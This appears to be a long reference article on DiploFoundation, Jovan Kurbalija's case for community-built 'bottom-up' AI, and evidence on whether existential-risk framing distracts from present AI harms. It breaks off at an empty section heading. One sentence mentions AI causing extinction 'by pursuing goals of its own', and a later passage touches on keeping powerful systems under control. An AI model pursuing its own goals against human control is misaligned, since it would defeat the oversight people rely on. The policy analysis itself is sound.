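# DiploFoundation on AI: the case for bottom-up AI and the criticism of existential-risk framing

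## DiploFoundation, Jovan Kurbalija and the terms of the debate

DiploFoundation, usually called Diplo, is a non-profit organisation that trains diplomats and officials, many of them from small and developing states, and follows international policy on digital technology. The governments of Malta and Switzerland founded it in 2002. Since at least 2023, its executive director, the former diplomat Jovan Kurbalija, has argued in Diplo's posts and conference sessions that people, organisations and communities can build artificial intelligence (AI) from their own knowledge and keep it under their own control. Diplo calls this bottom-up AI. He has also argued that public debate focuses too much on AI as a threat to human survival, and too little on present harms and the growing power of a few companies.

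### The organisation

Diplo began as a teaching unit at the Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies, a school for diplomats in Malta. According to a biography published by the Serbian organisation BIDD, Kurbalija set up the unit in 1992 to cover information technology and diplomacy, and it became DiploFoundation ten years later. A year after that, in 2003, governments argued over who should run the internet at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference in Geneva. In a speech titled *Digital Diplomacy*, the Swiss government described Diplo's mandate as helping small and developing states take part in internet governance, meaning the rules and institutions that keep the network running.

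A large country can send a specialist to each negotiation, while a small one may have only a few diplomats in Geneva to cover them all. Diplo's one-day workshop on data and digital diplomacy in April 2018 is typical of its work. More than 30 diplomats attended, from states such as Bhutan, Djibouti, Fiji and Paraguay, according to *Singapore and DiploFoundation partner to unlock the potential of Digital Diplomacy* (Permanent Mission of Singapore in Geneva, 2018).

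Most of the teaching is online. Diplo offered 30 certificate courses in 2024, on subjects from diplomatic law to writing prompts for AI, according to DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Up to 30 people take a course together. Each week they read a text on screen and comment in its margins, where the lecturers reply. Annotation comes up again in the case for bottom-up AI. Diplo also runs a master's programme with the University of Malta and custom courses for foreign ministries. Over 800 Mexican diplomats have taken its online training since 2004. By the end of 2024 its alumni network had more than 7,850 members.

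Diplo is small for an organisation with that reach, with 51 staff and associates and offices in Malta, Geneva, Belgrade and Washington. The founding governments keep close ties to it. A former Swiss ambassador chairs the seven-member board, which also includes Malta's ambassador for digital affairs and a former Maltese ambassador to the UN. Diplo's lecturers and fellows represent a wider range of views than its director's, and in 2024 they included Maxime Stauffer, who heads the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance.

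Diplo also runs the Geneva Internet Platform, which the Swiss foreign ministry and the Swiss communications office started in 2014 to strengthen Geneva as a centre for digital policy. Diplo supplies the experts, technology and administration, according to the platform's *Where technology meets humanity*. The platform briefs diplomats and hosts meetings, including more than 60 in 2024. Kurbalija heads both Diplo and the platform.

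The second body, the Digital Watch observatory, is a website belonging to the platform that tracks digital policy and reports on conferences. The Internet Society (2015) carried the announcement of its launch that September. DiploFoundation reports more than 3,000 news updates on the site in 2024 and 798,000 active users. Digital Watch describes itself as a "neutral one-stop shop". That may be fair for most subjects, but when it covers a talk by Kurbalija, it is reporting on the head of the organisation that runs it.

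### Who pays

DiploFoundation's income was €3.15 million in 2024, up from €2.86 million in 2023. It reports this income as a single figure in its annual accounts, and only some of its funders disclose how much they gave.

Malta gave Diplo €125,000 in 2023, a little over 4 per cent of Diplo's income that year, and budgeted the same amount for both 2024 and 2025, according to its Ministry for Finance's *Ministry for Foreign Affairs and Tourism* (2024). The Ford Foundation, a private American charity, has been a larger source. Its *Assisting civil society to efficiently and meaningfully participate in international digital policy* (2022) records a grant of $577,000 for the thirty months to October 2024, and its *For supporting the effective participation of Global Majority-based civil society organizations* (2024) records another of $400,000 for the two years to October 2026. Both grants are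 for helping civil society groups take part in international technology policy. The European Union co-funds a four-year project with the same aim, which Diplo coordinates.

Switzerland's share is harder to estimate. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs confirms in *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Malta* that Switzerland co-finances Diplo, but gives no amount. Switzerland also provides money in other ways: the federal authorities and the Canton of Geneva support the platform and Digital Watch, the Swiss development agency has a multi-year partnership with Diplo, and the foreign ministry set up a dialogue on cybersecurity that Diplo runs.

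Diplo's annual report lists none of the companies that build the leading AI models among its supporters, so criticizing them does not put a known source of income at risk. Diplo does have a stake in the argument for bottom-up AI. In 2024 it launched an AI Apprenticeship course in which participants build AI applications, partly with Diplo's own tools. If more ministries decide to build their own AI, demand for this kind of training will grow. This doesn't discredit the argument, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

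### Jovan Kurbalija

Kurbalija's background is in international law, diplomacy and information technology. At a 2024 conference session, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Intelligent machines and society* (2024), he said his work on AI began with his 1992 master's thesis on international law and expert systems. An expert system is a program that follows rules written by hand, such as "if a state has done this, then it has breached that obligation". Today's systems learn from examples instead, so the thesis is evidence of a long interest in AI more than of expertise in how companies now train models.

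He is known for his work on internet governance. In 1997 he drew up a classification of digital policy issues, which he later used in his textbook *An Introduction to Internet Governance*. The book had reached its seventh edition by the time of Digital Watch's *Launch of the Geneva Digital Atlas*. The Digital Watch observatory still sorts its material by a version of his classification.

He has also worked inside the UN institutions he comments on, and his organisation still earns part of its income in that field. According to Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija*, he was a member of the UN Working Group on Internet Governance in 2004 and 2005, and from 2006 to 2010 he advised the chairman of the Internet Governance Forum, the annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss the internet without negotiating treaties. In 2018 and 2019 he was co-executive director of the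 secretariat of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which the Secretary-General had asked for advice on how states, companies and others could work together on digital technology. He took leave from Diplo and the platform for the post, according to ITIF's *Jovan Kurbalija*, a biography from that time on the Washington think tank's website.

### Models, weights and openness

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the words "The ambassador signed the", it calculates a probability for every word that might come next, high for "treaty" and very low for "giraffe". (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A chatbot writes an answer by repeating these steps several hundred times.

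The calculation is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers by which the program multiplies. A model may have billions of weights, which start out random. In training, a computer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and checks each prediction against the actual next word. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right word. This error is zero if *p* is 1 and rises as *p* falls. After each batch of text, the computer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Further training on examples of good answers then turns the text predictor into an assistant.

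A model's weights are a file, and whoever holds the file can run the model. With a closed model, the company keeps the file on its own computers, and customers send their questions there. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, and the developer cannot take the copy back. A ministry can then run the model on its own server, so that its questions and documents never leave the building, and can train it further on its own material.

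In the strict sense, open-source AI requires public code and public information about the training data, as well as public weights. A ministry with only the weights can use and change the model, but if something goes wrong, it cannot find out which texts the developer chose or left out, and it cannot repeat the training. Diplo often uses "open source" both for models that meet the strict definition and for those that are only open-weight. In a 2023 talk, Kurbalija gave Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight, as an example of open-source AI. Many people in the field use the term this way, but open-weight models do not necessarily offer the benefits that depend on public training data.

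A model's size limits who can run it. Each weight commonly takes two bytes of storage, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good phone. A model with a trillion weights needs about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a rack of specialised chips to answer at a useful speed. A small language model is one that can run on a phone or an organisation's own server, though there is no agreed size cut-off. Small models can be open or closed.

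Diplo's projects also use knowledge graphs, which store facts and ideas as linked items (Malta, founded, Diplo) that a program can search and follow. A person can read and correct a link directly, which is hard to do with a fact spread over billions of weights.

### Frontier labs and existential risk

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI models. Existential risk, in this debate, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A cyberattack that blacked out a continent for a month would be a catastrophe, but it would not count as existential because people would recover from it. Kurbalija contrasts the long-term danger of existential risk with risks he regards as immediate or mid-term.

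Kurbalija makes two claims that are easily confused. The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk takes attention away from present harms. The concentration claim is that existential-risk framing, the habit of presenting AI chiefly as a threat to human survival, helps a few frontier labs gain or keep power. Either claim could be true without the other, and both could be true even if the risk is real. Evidence about newspaper coverage or public concern bears on distraction, for example, while evidence about lobbying and licensing rules bears on concentration.

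### Where the arguments appear

Kurbalija and Diplo have set out the two arguments over about three years, in these texts and talks among others:

- October 2023: a session on bottom-up AI at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto
- November 2023: a post on the risks of AI
- December 2024: a session on intelligent machines and society at the forum in Riyadh
- 2025: a post on open-source AI
- January 2026: a forecast for the year
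- July 2026: a post on open and closed models

The posts are the most reliable sources, since the writers chose their words and had time to revise them. The records of the talks are rougher. The Kyoto talk is preserved in a captioner's transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect* (2023), which the forum warns "should not be treated as an authoritative record". The transcript has "in VIDA" for the chipmaker Nvidia and, apparently, "charge GDP tad" for ChatGPT. These errors are harmless because a reader can guess the original. The words the captioner could not hear are a bigger problem. Each is replaced by a question mark in brackets, and one of these falls in the middle of a sentence about the dangers of AI.

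Diplo's own account of the session, Digital Watch's *Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect* (2023), reads far more smoothly, but Diplo's AI system generated it from the recording. According to a notice at the top, nobody can guarantee its accuracy, and the official record is on the forum's website. The transcript there also carries a disclaimer.

In the transcript, Kurbalija raises the question of whether humanity will survive AI and calls himself "very critical and skeptical" about that discussion. The generated summary of his remarks doesn't mention human survival, so one of his two arguments is nearly absent from the record of his talk. The closest point, a call to deal with today's problems before future ones, appears under the name of his colleague Sorina Teleanu, Diplo's director of knowledge. Further down the page, the software calls Kurbalija "the esteemed Director",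 which is not neutral language for an observatory.

Such reports are a large part of what Digital Watch publishes on conferences. DiploFoundation lists the 2024 forum among the events it covered with AI, along with a UN trade conference for which it produced more than 120 session reports. The Riyadh transcript has the same kind of flaws as the one from Kyoto. It has Kurbalija dating the start of neural networks, the technology behind language models, to five years before he spoke, although researchers had been building them since the 1950s. Either Kurbalija or the software could have made the mistake, and the page doesn't show which.

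Kurbalija also speaks more loosely than he would probably write. When describing the people who worry most about AI's distant future, he told the Riyadh audience "I'm simplifying" and, a moment later, "I'm caricaturing a bit". It would be unfair to hold him to every word of this passage or to treat it as a description of what his opponents believe.

Even the documents that people at Diplo prepared with care need checking. The annual report gives the growth in Digital Watch's users during 2024 as 57 per cent, but the growth calculated from the user numbers directly above is 77 per cent. The 57 per cent figure is correct for Diplo's main website, which is covered one table earlier.

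## The argument for AI that communities build and own

Kurbalija's case for bottom-up AI begins with a distinction between data and knowledge. Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026) is the record of a January webinar in which he said that data "is just ingredients". His example was the webinar itself. If anyone had switched on an AI summariser, the company behind it would have received more than names and log-in times. It would have had the speakers' insights and reflections. From there the argument has four steps:

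1. AI companies now capture this kind of knowledge on a large scale.
2. Whoever holds it gains power over the people who produced it.
3. People have an alternative, because local AI is "technically feasible, financially affordable, and ethically desirable".
4. They should therefore keep their knowledge and choose what to share.

Kurbalija objects to tools that leave people no choice about sharing, not to sharing itself, and Diplo publishes much of its own work. In Digital Watch's transcript of the Riyadh session, he says that people who use ChatGPT are training the model. Whether they are depends on the product and the contract. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a review by the organisation behind the Firefox browser, lists zero data retention, which means the provider does not store a customer's text, among the features that closed providers package by default. A ministry with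 a contract on those terms has less to fear from capture, though it has to trust the company to honour them.

Kurbalija's closest example for the second step is a man in Serbia who had built a business on YouTube. YouTube removed his channel and ignored his complaints, and his government could not help. When the webinar's moderator asked about "techno-feudalism", the idea that people now depend on technology companies as peasants depended on lords, Kurbalija went further and warned of "techno-slavery". He said peasants had some agency, while people who pass all their knowledge to big systems could lose the right to make choices. He presented this as a risk and said he did not want to be alarmist, but he didn't explain how handing over knowledge would lead to such a severe loss of choice. The Serbian case supports the more modest claim that it is dangerous to depend on a company that nobody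 can force to answer a complaint.

The argument also covers knowledge that AI companies have not captured, such as Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition in which a person is a person through other people. According to the Internet Governance Forum transcript, Kurbalija told the Kyoto audience that people will ask AI about family, happiness and the individual's place in the community, and that European thought alone should not shape the answers. Language models learn from text, so a tradition passed on mainly through speech and custom has little influence on them unless somebody writes it down. He called this the first building block of bottom-up AI.

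A young Brazilian in the audience asked whether anyone was doing this for small communities. Kurbalija answered that it was technically easy but organisationally hard, and that no initiative existed. At least some language projects now exist. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. ICTworks' *Rethinking Open Source in the Age of Foundational AI Models* (2025) describes how researchers at the African company Lelapa AI shrink a multilingual model, InkubaLM, so it can run locally. Both projects are closer to transcription and translation than to what Kurbalija has in mind. A model can handle a language well and still draw on ideas from elsewhere when it answers a question about family duty.

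### From a highlighted paragraph to an answer

Diplo's method grew out of the margin comments in its online courses. Kurbalija had software made for these comments about twenty years ago. In Kyoto, he argued that AI companies were running short of good text and had begun paying people in Kenya and elsewhere to label more of it. Diplo's staff and students label text as they work, which produces high-quality data as a by-product.

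He sketched the start of an example, an article on the Middle East that he and Sorina Teleanu read together. With some invented details, the whole process looks like this:

1. A paragraph argues that a ceasefire needs outside monitors. Kurbalija highlights it and asks Teleanu in the margin what she thinks.
2. She replies that monitors succeeded in an earlier conflict only after both sides gave them access.
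3. The software stores the paragraph, the question and the reply, with their authors. The highlight marks the paragraph as important, which nobody could tell from the bare article.
4. A knowledge graph links the paragraph to "ceasefire" and "monitors", and links Teleanu's reply to the paragraph as a condition on it.
5. Months later, a colleague asks Diplo's chatbot whether to support a monitoring mission. A search program finds the paragraph and the reply and adds them to the colleague's question.
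6. A language model turns this material into an answer: monitors help if both sides grant access. Links below the answer lead to the article and to Teleanu's note.

The last two steps are retrieval-augmented generation. Lamprecht names it in *Crafting AI* as a technique of DiploAI, Diplo's in-house platform. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so if Diplo deletes Teleanu's note, the chatbot can no longer find it. The knowledge stays in documents that Diplo holds, while the ability to write fluently comes from a model that someone else trained.

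Highlighting can favour some views over others. Diplo repeated its Internet Governance Forum session at a UN trade conference in December 2023. According to the AI-generated report of that event, a participant, Yung-Hsuan Wu, warned that an institution that leaves highlighting to an outside tool lets others decide what is important. Another speaker recalled the drafting of the final document at NETmundial, a conference on internet governance, where people read the contributions and gave each a weight. Participants wanted seats in the working groups to make sure their views counted. The same struggle could happen inside a ministry, between the people who annotate and those who don't.

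### The summer school, the reports and the course

In summer 2023 Teleanu taught a course with the College of Europe, a postgraduate school, in which 25 students spent about ten days simulating negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. Teams played China, the United States, Brazil, civil society and the technical community. Diplo's staff in Belgrade gave each team an AI adviser, which drew on documents about internet governance and on submissions to the real talks from governments and others. Teleanu reported that students used the advisers to sharpen their wording and learn about their own side, and concluded that they could not simply rely on the answers. Every team had an adviser, so there was no comparison group.

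Diplo applied similar tools to speeches at the UN General Assembly that September. Its software transcribed the statements and listed what each country had said about AI. Kurbalija argues that a state with three diplomats in Geneva cannot follow every meeting on health, migration and human rights, but software could alert them when a working group discusses their country's maritime security. In Riyadh he demonstrated a chatbot that answered questions about the forum's sessions. When he asked about AI governance, the chatbot listed the speakers it had drawn on under its answer, with links to the transcripts.

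None of these accounts includes an error rate or a comparison with reports written by people. The source links help readers check whether a speaker said what the chatbot attributes to them, but they don't show what the chatbot left out. For example, the generated summary of Kurbalija's Kyoto talk omits his remarks on human survival, and no link would reveal that omission.

Kurbalija says participants in the AI Apprenticeship course make a first chatbot in five minutes but need at least two months to make a good one. Anita Lamprecht, who took the course, writes that in the third week participants picked subjects they already knew, so that they could spot mistakes, then uploaded documents, wrote standing instructions for the chatbot and chose a language model. She made two chatbots, one on child safety in the metaverse and one for working through the many UN documents on virtual worlds. She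 values being able to swap one language model for another "at the click of a mouse", and sees this as keeping ownership and control. Her post carries the credit "supported by Diplo AI and Gemini", and Gemini is Google's closed model.

### Data, weights and computing power

Ownership can mean three things here, and a community may have one without the others.

| System | Data | Weights | Computing power |
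|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that uses an outside AI service | The community's | The AI company's | The AI company's |
| Open-weight model on a ministry's server | The ministry's | The ministry has a copy, but did not train it | The ministry's, enough to run a model but not to train a large one |
| Swiss national model | Public | Public; a public consortium trained it | Public supercomputers |

Diplo's position is hard to place in the table. Kurbalija said in Riyadh that everything Diplo used was open source, including its language models. Thirteen months later, speaking of links to AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, he estimated that Diplo had close to 500 connections through APIs, which let one organisation's software send requests to another's. He called these connections potential backdoors for attackers. Diplo's practice may have changed in between, or many of the connections may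 go to tools other than language models.

Besides affecting security, the connections can expose the knowledge that the method is meant to keep local. When a retrieval system uses a model on a company's computers, it sends the company the relevant passages along with each question. In the ceasefire example, the company would receive the paragraph and Teleanu's comment on it. Kurbalija says the critical issue for 2026 is whether a person's AI stays local or connects to a central system. By that test, a chatbot with well-kept data and a rented model is only partly bottom-up. Being able to swap models makes it easier to leave a provider, but the next provider also receives the passages. For people who cannot build their own AI, he recommends common standards as a fallback, so that they could move between platforms. He concedes that Diplo's chatbots are interoperable only within Diplo's system.

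Running an open-weight model locally solves that problem, but a participant called Parminder raised another at the December 2023 session. A system built on a small collection of documents still relies on patterns, including biases, that its model learned from a huge body of text. Notes on ubuntu, for example, would be processed by a model whose developer chose the training text for other purposes.

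Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that uncritical adoption of Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". A Tony Blair Institute account of Ukraine's digital policy describes a "sovereign" language model based on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. Depending on an open-weight model is less bad than depending on a closed one. OpenAI can cut off a customer, but neither Google nor a Chinese lab can take back a file that a ministry has downloaded, or recall it from someone who misuses it. The ministry still has no say over how the developer trained the model and no assurance that the developer will release another.

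*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) proposes to fill that gap with public AI, meaning publicly run infrastructure and institutions that keep models accessible and govern them in the public interest. The Swiss model shows that a public consortium can do this, but many states could not. Even Europe hosts only 5 to 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power, against about 75 per cent in the United States, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Kurbalija advises the prime minister of an imaginary small country to skip the race for computing power and spend the money on schools, open-source platforms and the preservation of local knowledge. This would give the country its own data and a choice of model weights trained by others, at a much lower cost than full independence.

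He is confident that the supply of open models will last. In a post summarised in Digital Watch's *The strategic shift toward open-source AI*, he compares them to TCP/IP and Linux. TCP/IP, the internet's rules for exchanging data, beat the OSI standard in the 1980s, and Linux, the free operating system, outpaced expensive competitors in the 1990s. The comparison works for cost, since anyone can copy an open model and many companies can compete to run it. It works less well for how the models improve. Linux programmers can read the source code, fix a fault and send the correction back. In a Linux Foundation (2025) report, Michael Yuan, founder of the open-source group GOSIM, likens published weights to compiled binaries, machine-readable programs that people cannot easily read or repair. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the training-data information that the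 strict definition requires. Volunteers can adapt these models, but the next major version depends on whether a company or a government pays for it.

### The plateau, the agents and the 80 per cent

Local AI would look even better if the largest models stopped improving, because small ones could then catch up. In January 2026 Kurbalija said this was happening. He argued that large language models had conceptual and mathematical limits, and that more Nvidia chips would not bring better answers.

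The figures that OpenAI published in November support the opposite conclusion. They show the average prediction error (−log *p*) of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code that was not in the training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second.

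The sample is code from one company, and the steep part of the curve is short. One possible explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the pace may not last, but this doesn't support Kurbalija's argument, because the slow years would then be due to one company's engineering trouble, not a mathematical limit. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, showing that the company's error has been falling too.

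Models kept becoming more capable even in the slow years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for its later model o3, although the two had roughly the same prediction error. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The research group Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated at about the time such methods spread, although one of its measures, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, rose at a steady rate.

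Kurbalija also predicted that agents would not be the critical development of 2026. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. He expected some good applications but thought agents depended on people changing how they work, which takes time. Progress was already fast when he spoke. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's estimates, the length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Mozilla's review, which draws on METR's data, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were finding it harder to measure the abilities that matter for AI research.

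The forecast was wrong for software, but his reason for it holds up better. METR's *Notes* include Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. But they also include a March study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code that had passed automatic tests, so people still had to check the work.

He was more accurate about open models, which he named as one of the year's three main developments. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Agents, which he had played down, contributed a lot to that success.

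The plateau also underlies what Kurbalija calls the AI Pareto paradox, in which 80 per cent of investment goes into computing hardware and brings 20 per cent of the impact, while the other 20 per cent, spent on knowledge, skills and organisation, brings 80 per cent. *The limits of raw computing power in AI*, Digital Watch's summary of the post in which he sets out the idea, has no data for these figures. The closest evidence is an estimate from Deloitte's technology chief, Bill Briggs, reported by Lichtenberg (2025) in *Fortune*, that companies put 93 per cent of their AI budgets into technology and 7 per cent into the people who are supposed to use it. Technology here includes software, and the estimate doesn't cover what companies get for their spending. Kurbalija's figures are a slogan, though many organisations probably do spend too little on training.

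### What a small local model can do

The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored each major open-weight model on a common index and found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a ministry that wanted to avoid Chinese models would be about three months further behind. The true gap may be wider, because labs can reach a score with private models before releasing them.

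These models are enormous, though, and few ministries could run one. In Mozilla's September figures, which use a different index, the best open model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Hardware is also only part of the cost. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27 per cent named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24 per cent named maintenance and 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those with closed ones. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it had no motive to exaggerate these problems. Open models may be "financially affordable" to download, but less so once the staff who maintain them are included.

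Kurbalija replies that most people don't need a giant model. When he analysed his own writing, he found that he uses 3,000 to 4,000 words and about 30 ways of framing an issue, which a small AI could surely cover. But he counted only his own writing. A diplomat's assistant also has to interpret what other people write, in legal, scientific and political language that the diplomat may never use.

How much a small model loses depends on the task. Some jobs are narrow enough for a phone. In one of Mozilla's examples, farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. The loss is greater in expert professional work, where even Kimi K3, a very large model, trailed the closed Claude Fable 5 by 92 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Under the usual formula, graders would prefer Claude's work about 63 per cent of the time. Very long documents are another weakness.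 In a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent.

Diplo's kind of chatbot avoids that last problem because the model has to read only the few passages that the search program picks out. A small local model could plausibly find what a ministry said about fisheries in 2019 and summarise it with a link to the source, but it is much less plausible that it could draft a negotiating position from scratch. None of these tests used diplomatic work, but a ministry could run its own cheaply. It could choose questions the way Lamprecht's class chose its subjects, by taking a hundred to which the staff already know the answers, and count how many the local model gets right.

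## The criticism of existential-risk framing and the replies to it

Diplo offers bottom-up AI mainly as a remedy for the danger that a few companies will come to control other people's knowledge. In a November 2023 post, *How can we deal with AI risks?*, Kurbalija places this danger in the second of three classes of risk, whose names echo a saying of Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary.

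| Class | Kurbalija's examples | Policy tools |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term, "known knowns" | Job losses, fake text and video, misuse in schools, new cyberattacks | Mostly existing regulation, with more effort behind it |
| Mid-term, "known unknowns" | A few big companies control AI knowledge within 5 to 10 years | Competition law, data protection, intellectual property law |
| Long-term, "unknown unknowns" | Human extinction | Scenario building, the precautionary principle |

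The tools in the last row come from climate policy. Scenario building means planning what to do in several possible futures. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of proof is no excuse for ignoring a grave danger.

Kurbalija criticizes an "oversized focus" on future AI, but he asks governments to address all three classes of risk. He does not dismiss extinction, and his tone is milder than it was in Kyoto a month earlier. Someone who thought extinction fairly likely could accept every recommendation in the post and disagree only about how much attention each class deserves.

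The third label doesn't quite fit extinction. An unknown unknown is something nobody has thought of, but researchers have described how AI might lead to extinction, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by pursuing goals of its own. They don't have a reliable probability for it. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, points out that there are no past cases to count, so a figure such as 10 per cent reflects somebody's confidence rather than measured odds, though he adds that the danger may still be real. On this view extinction is a known unknown, like monopoly.

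Kurbalija's example of the imbalance is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union had agreed to the week before at the UK's AI Safety Summit. He writes that it focused heavily on long-term risks, mentioned short-term ones "only in passing" and left out mid-term ones. The text published by the UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), supports part of this. It contains nothing on monopolies, as he says, but a full paragraph covers fairness, bias, privacy, deceptive content and other present concerns, and the governments call all of them "critically important". The declaration uses the word "catastrophic" once and does not use the word "extinction".

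The governments did give frontier AI more space in the declaration, and the joint agenda at the end covers nothing else. But even when discussing frontier AI, they single out dangers in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, two of which are close to items on Kurbalija's short-term list. His description fits the summit better than it fits the declaration, because the event brought long-term risks to the forefront, as the Washington think tank CSIS concluded in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*.

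In Kyoto, Kurbalija had also given a historical reason to distrust talk of the future. According to the Internet Governance Forum transcript, he said that certain ideologies, which he didn't name, had told people to forget about today because they would be happy when the bright future came. The comparison fits people who promise that AI will bring abundance better than people who warn about it, because those who warn of disaster usually want action now, such as safety tests or slower development, rather than patience with present hardship. Asking people to make sacrifices today for a distant benefit can also be honest, as it is in climate policy, which Kurbalija recommends borrowing from.

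### The evidence on distraction

If talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms, reading about AI destroying humanity should make people worry less about biased software and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

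One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were and how much impact they would have.

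In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In the third experiment, ratings for immediate harms rose by only 0.12 points, which could be due to chance.

One result gives Kurbalija some support. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the result fell just short of the threshold (*P* = 0.051). The third experiment repeated the question with 4,800 people, and the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and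 indistinguishable from zero. Participants also consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

Campaigners have found the same public priorities. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that extinction narratives have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This supports Kurbalija's advice to talk about nearer harms. It also makes the distraction claim less likely to be true, because a message that moves so few people can hardly be taking up much public attention.

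The experiments measured opinions after five headlines, so they can't show what several years of such headlines do. Participants could also give every harm the top score, whereas a minister has to choose which harms to spend time on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also says that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

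For institutions the evidence is thinner. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument from critics' articles and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates, where they argue for self-regulation.
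3. It allows companies to steer discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

Critics argue that talk of existential risk has effects that distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment did surge, for example, but the launch of ChatGPT explains both the surge and the fear of existential risk. On legislation, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

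They also rely on a review of attention and funding data from 2023. While extinction risk was in the news, searches on AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew, and foundations kept funding organisations that work on those harms. The review is now dated and covers only the first months of the alarm. Foundations also often decide on grants long before they announce them, so some of the funding may have been decided before the alarm began.

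Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper is not from a neutral source. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to keep a powerful system under control, and a regulator with resources for only one kind of work has to choose. A narrow definition of "safety" can have a similar effect. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a scenario in which the word comes to mean only preventing catastrophes. Experts on everyday harms would then lose their place in political debates about safety, and developers could talk about safety while resisting effective rules.

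None of these studies looked at diplomats' agendas. The distraction claim is most plausible there because small missions cannot attend every meeting. Diplo could test the claim by using its software's lists of what countries say about AI at the UN to measure how the share of each class of risk changes, and whether one grows at another's expense.

### Harms with the same causes

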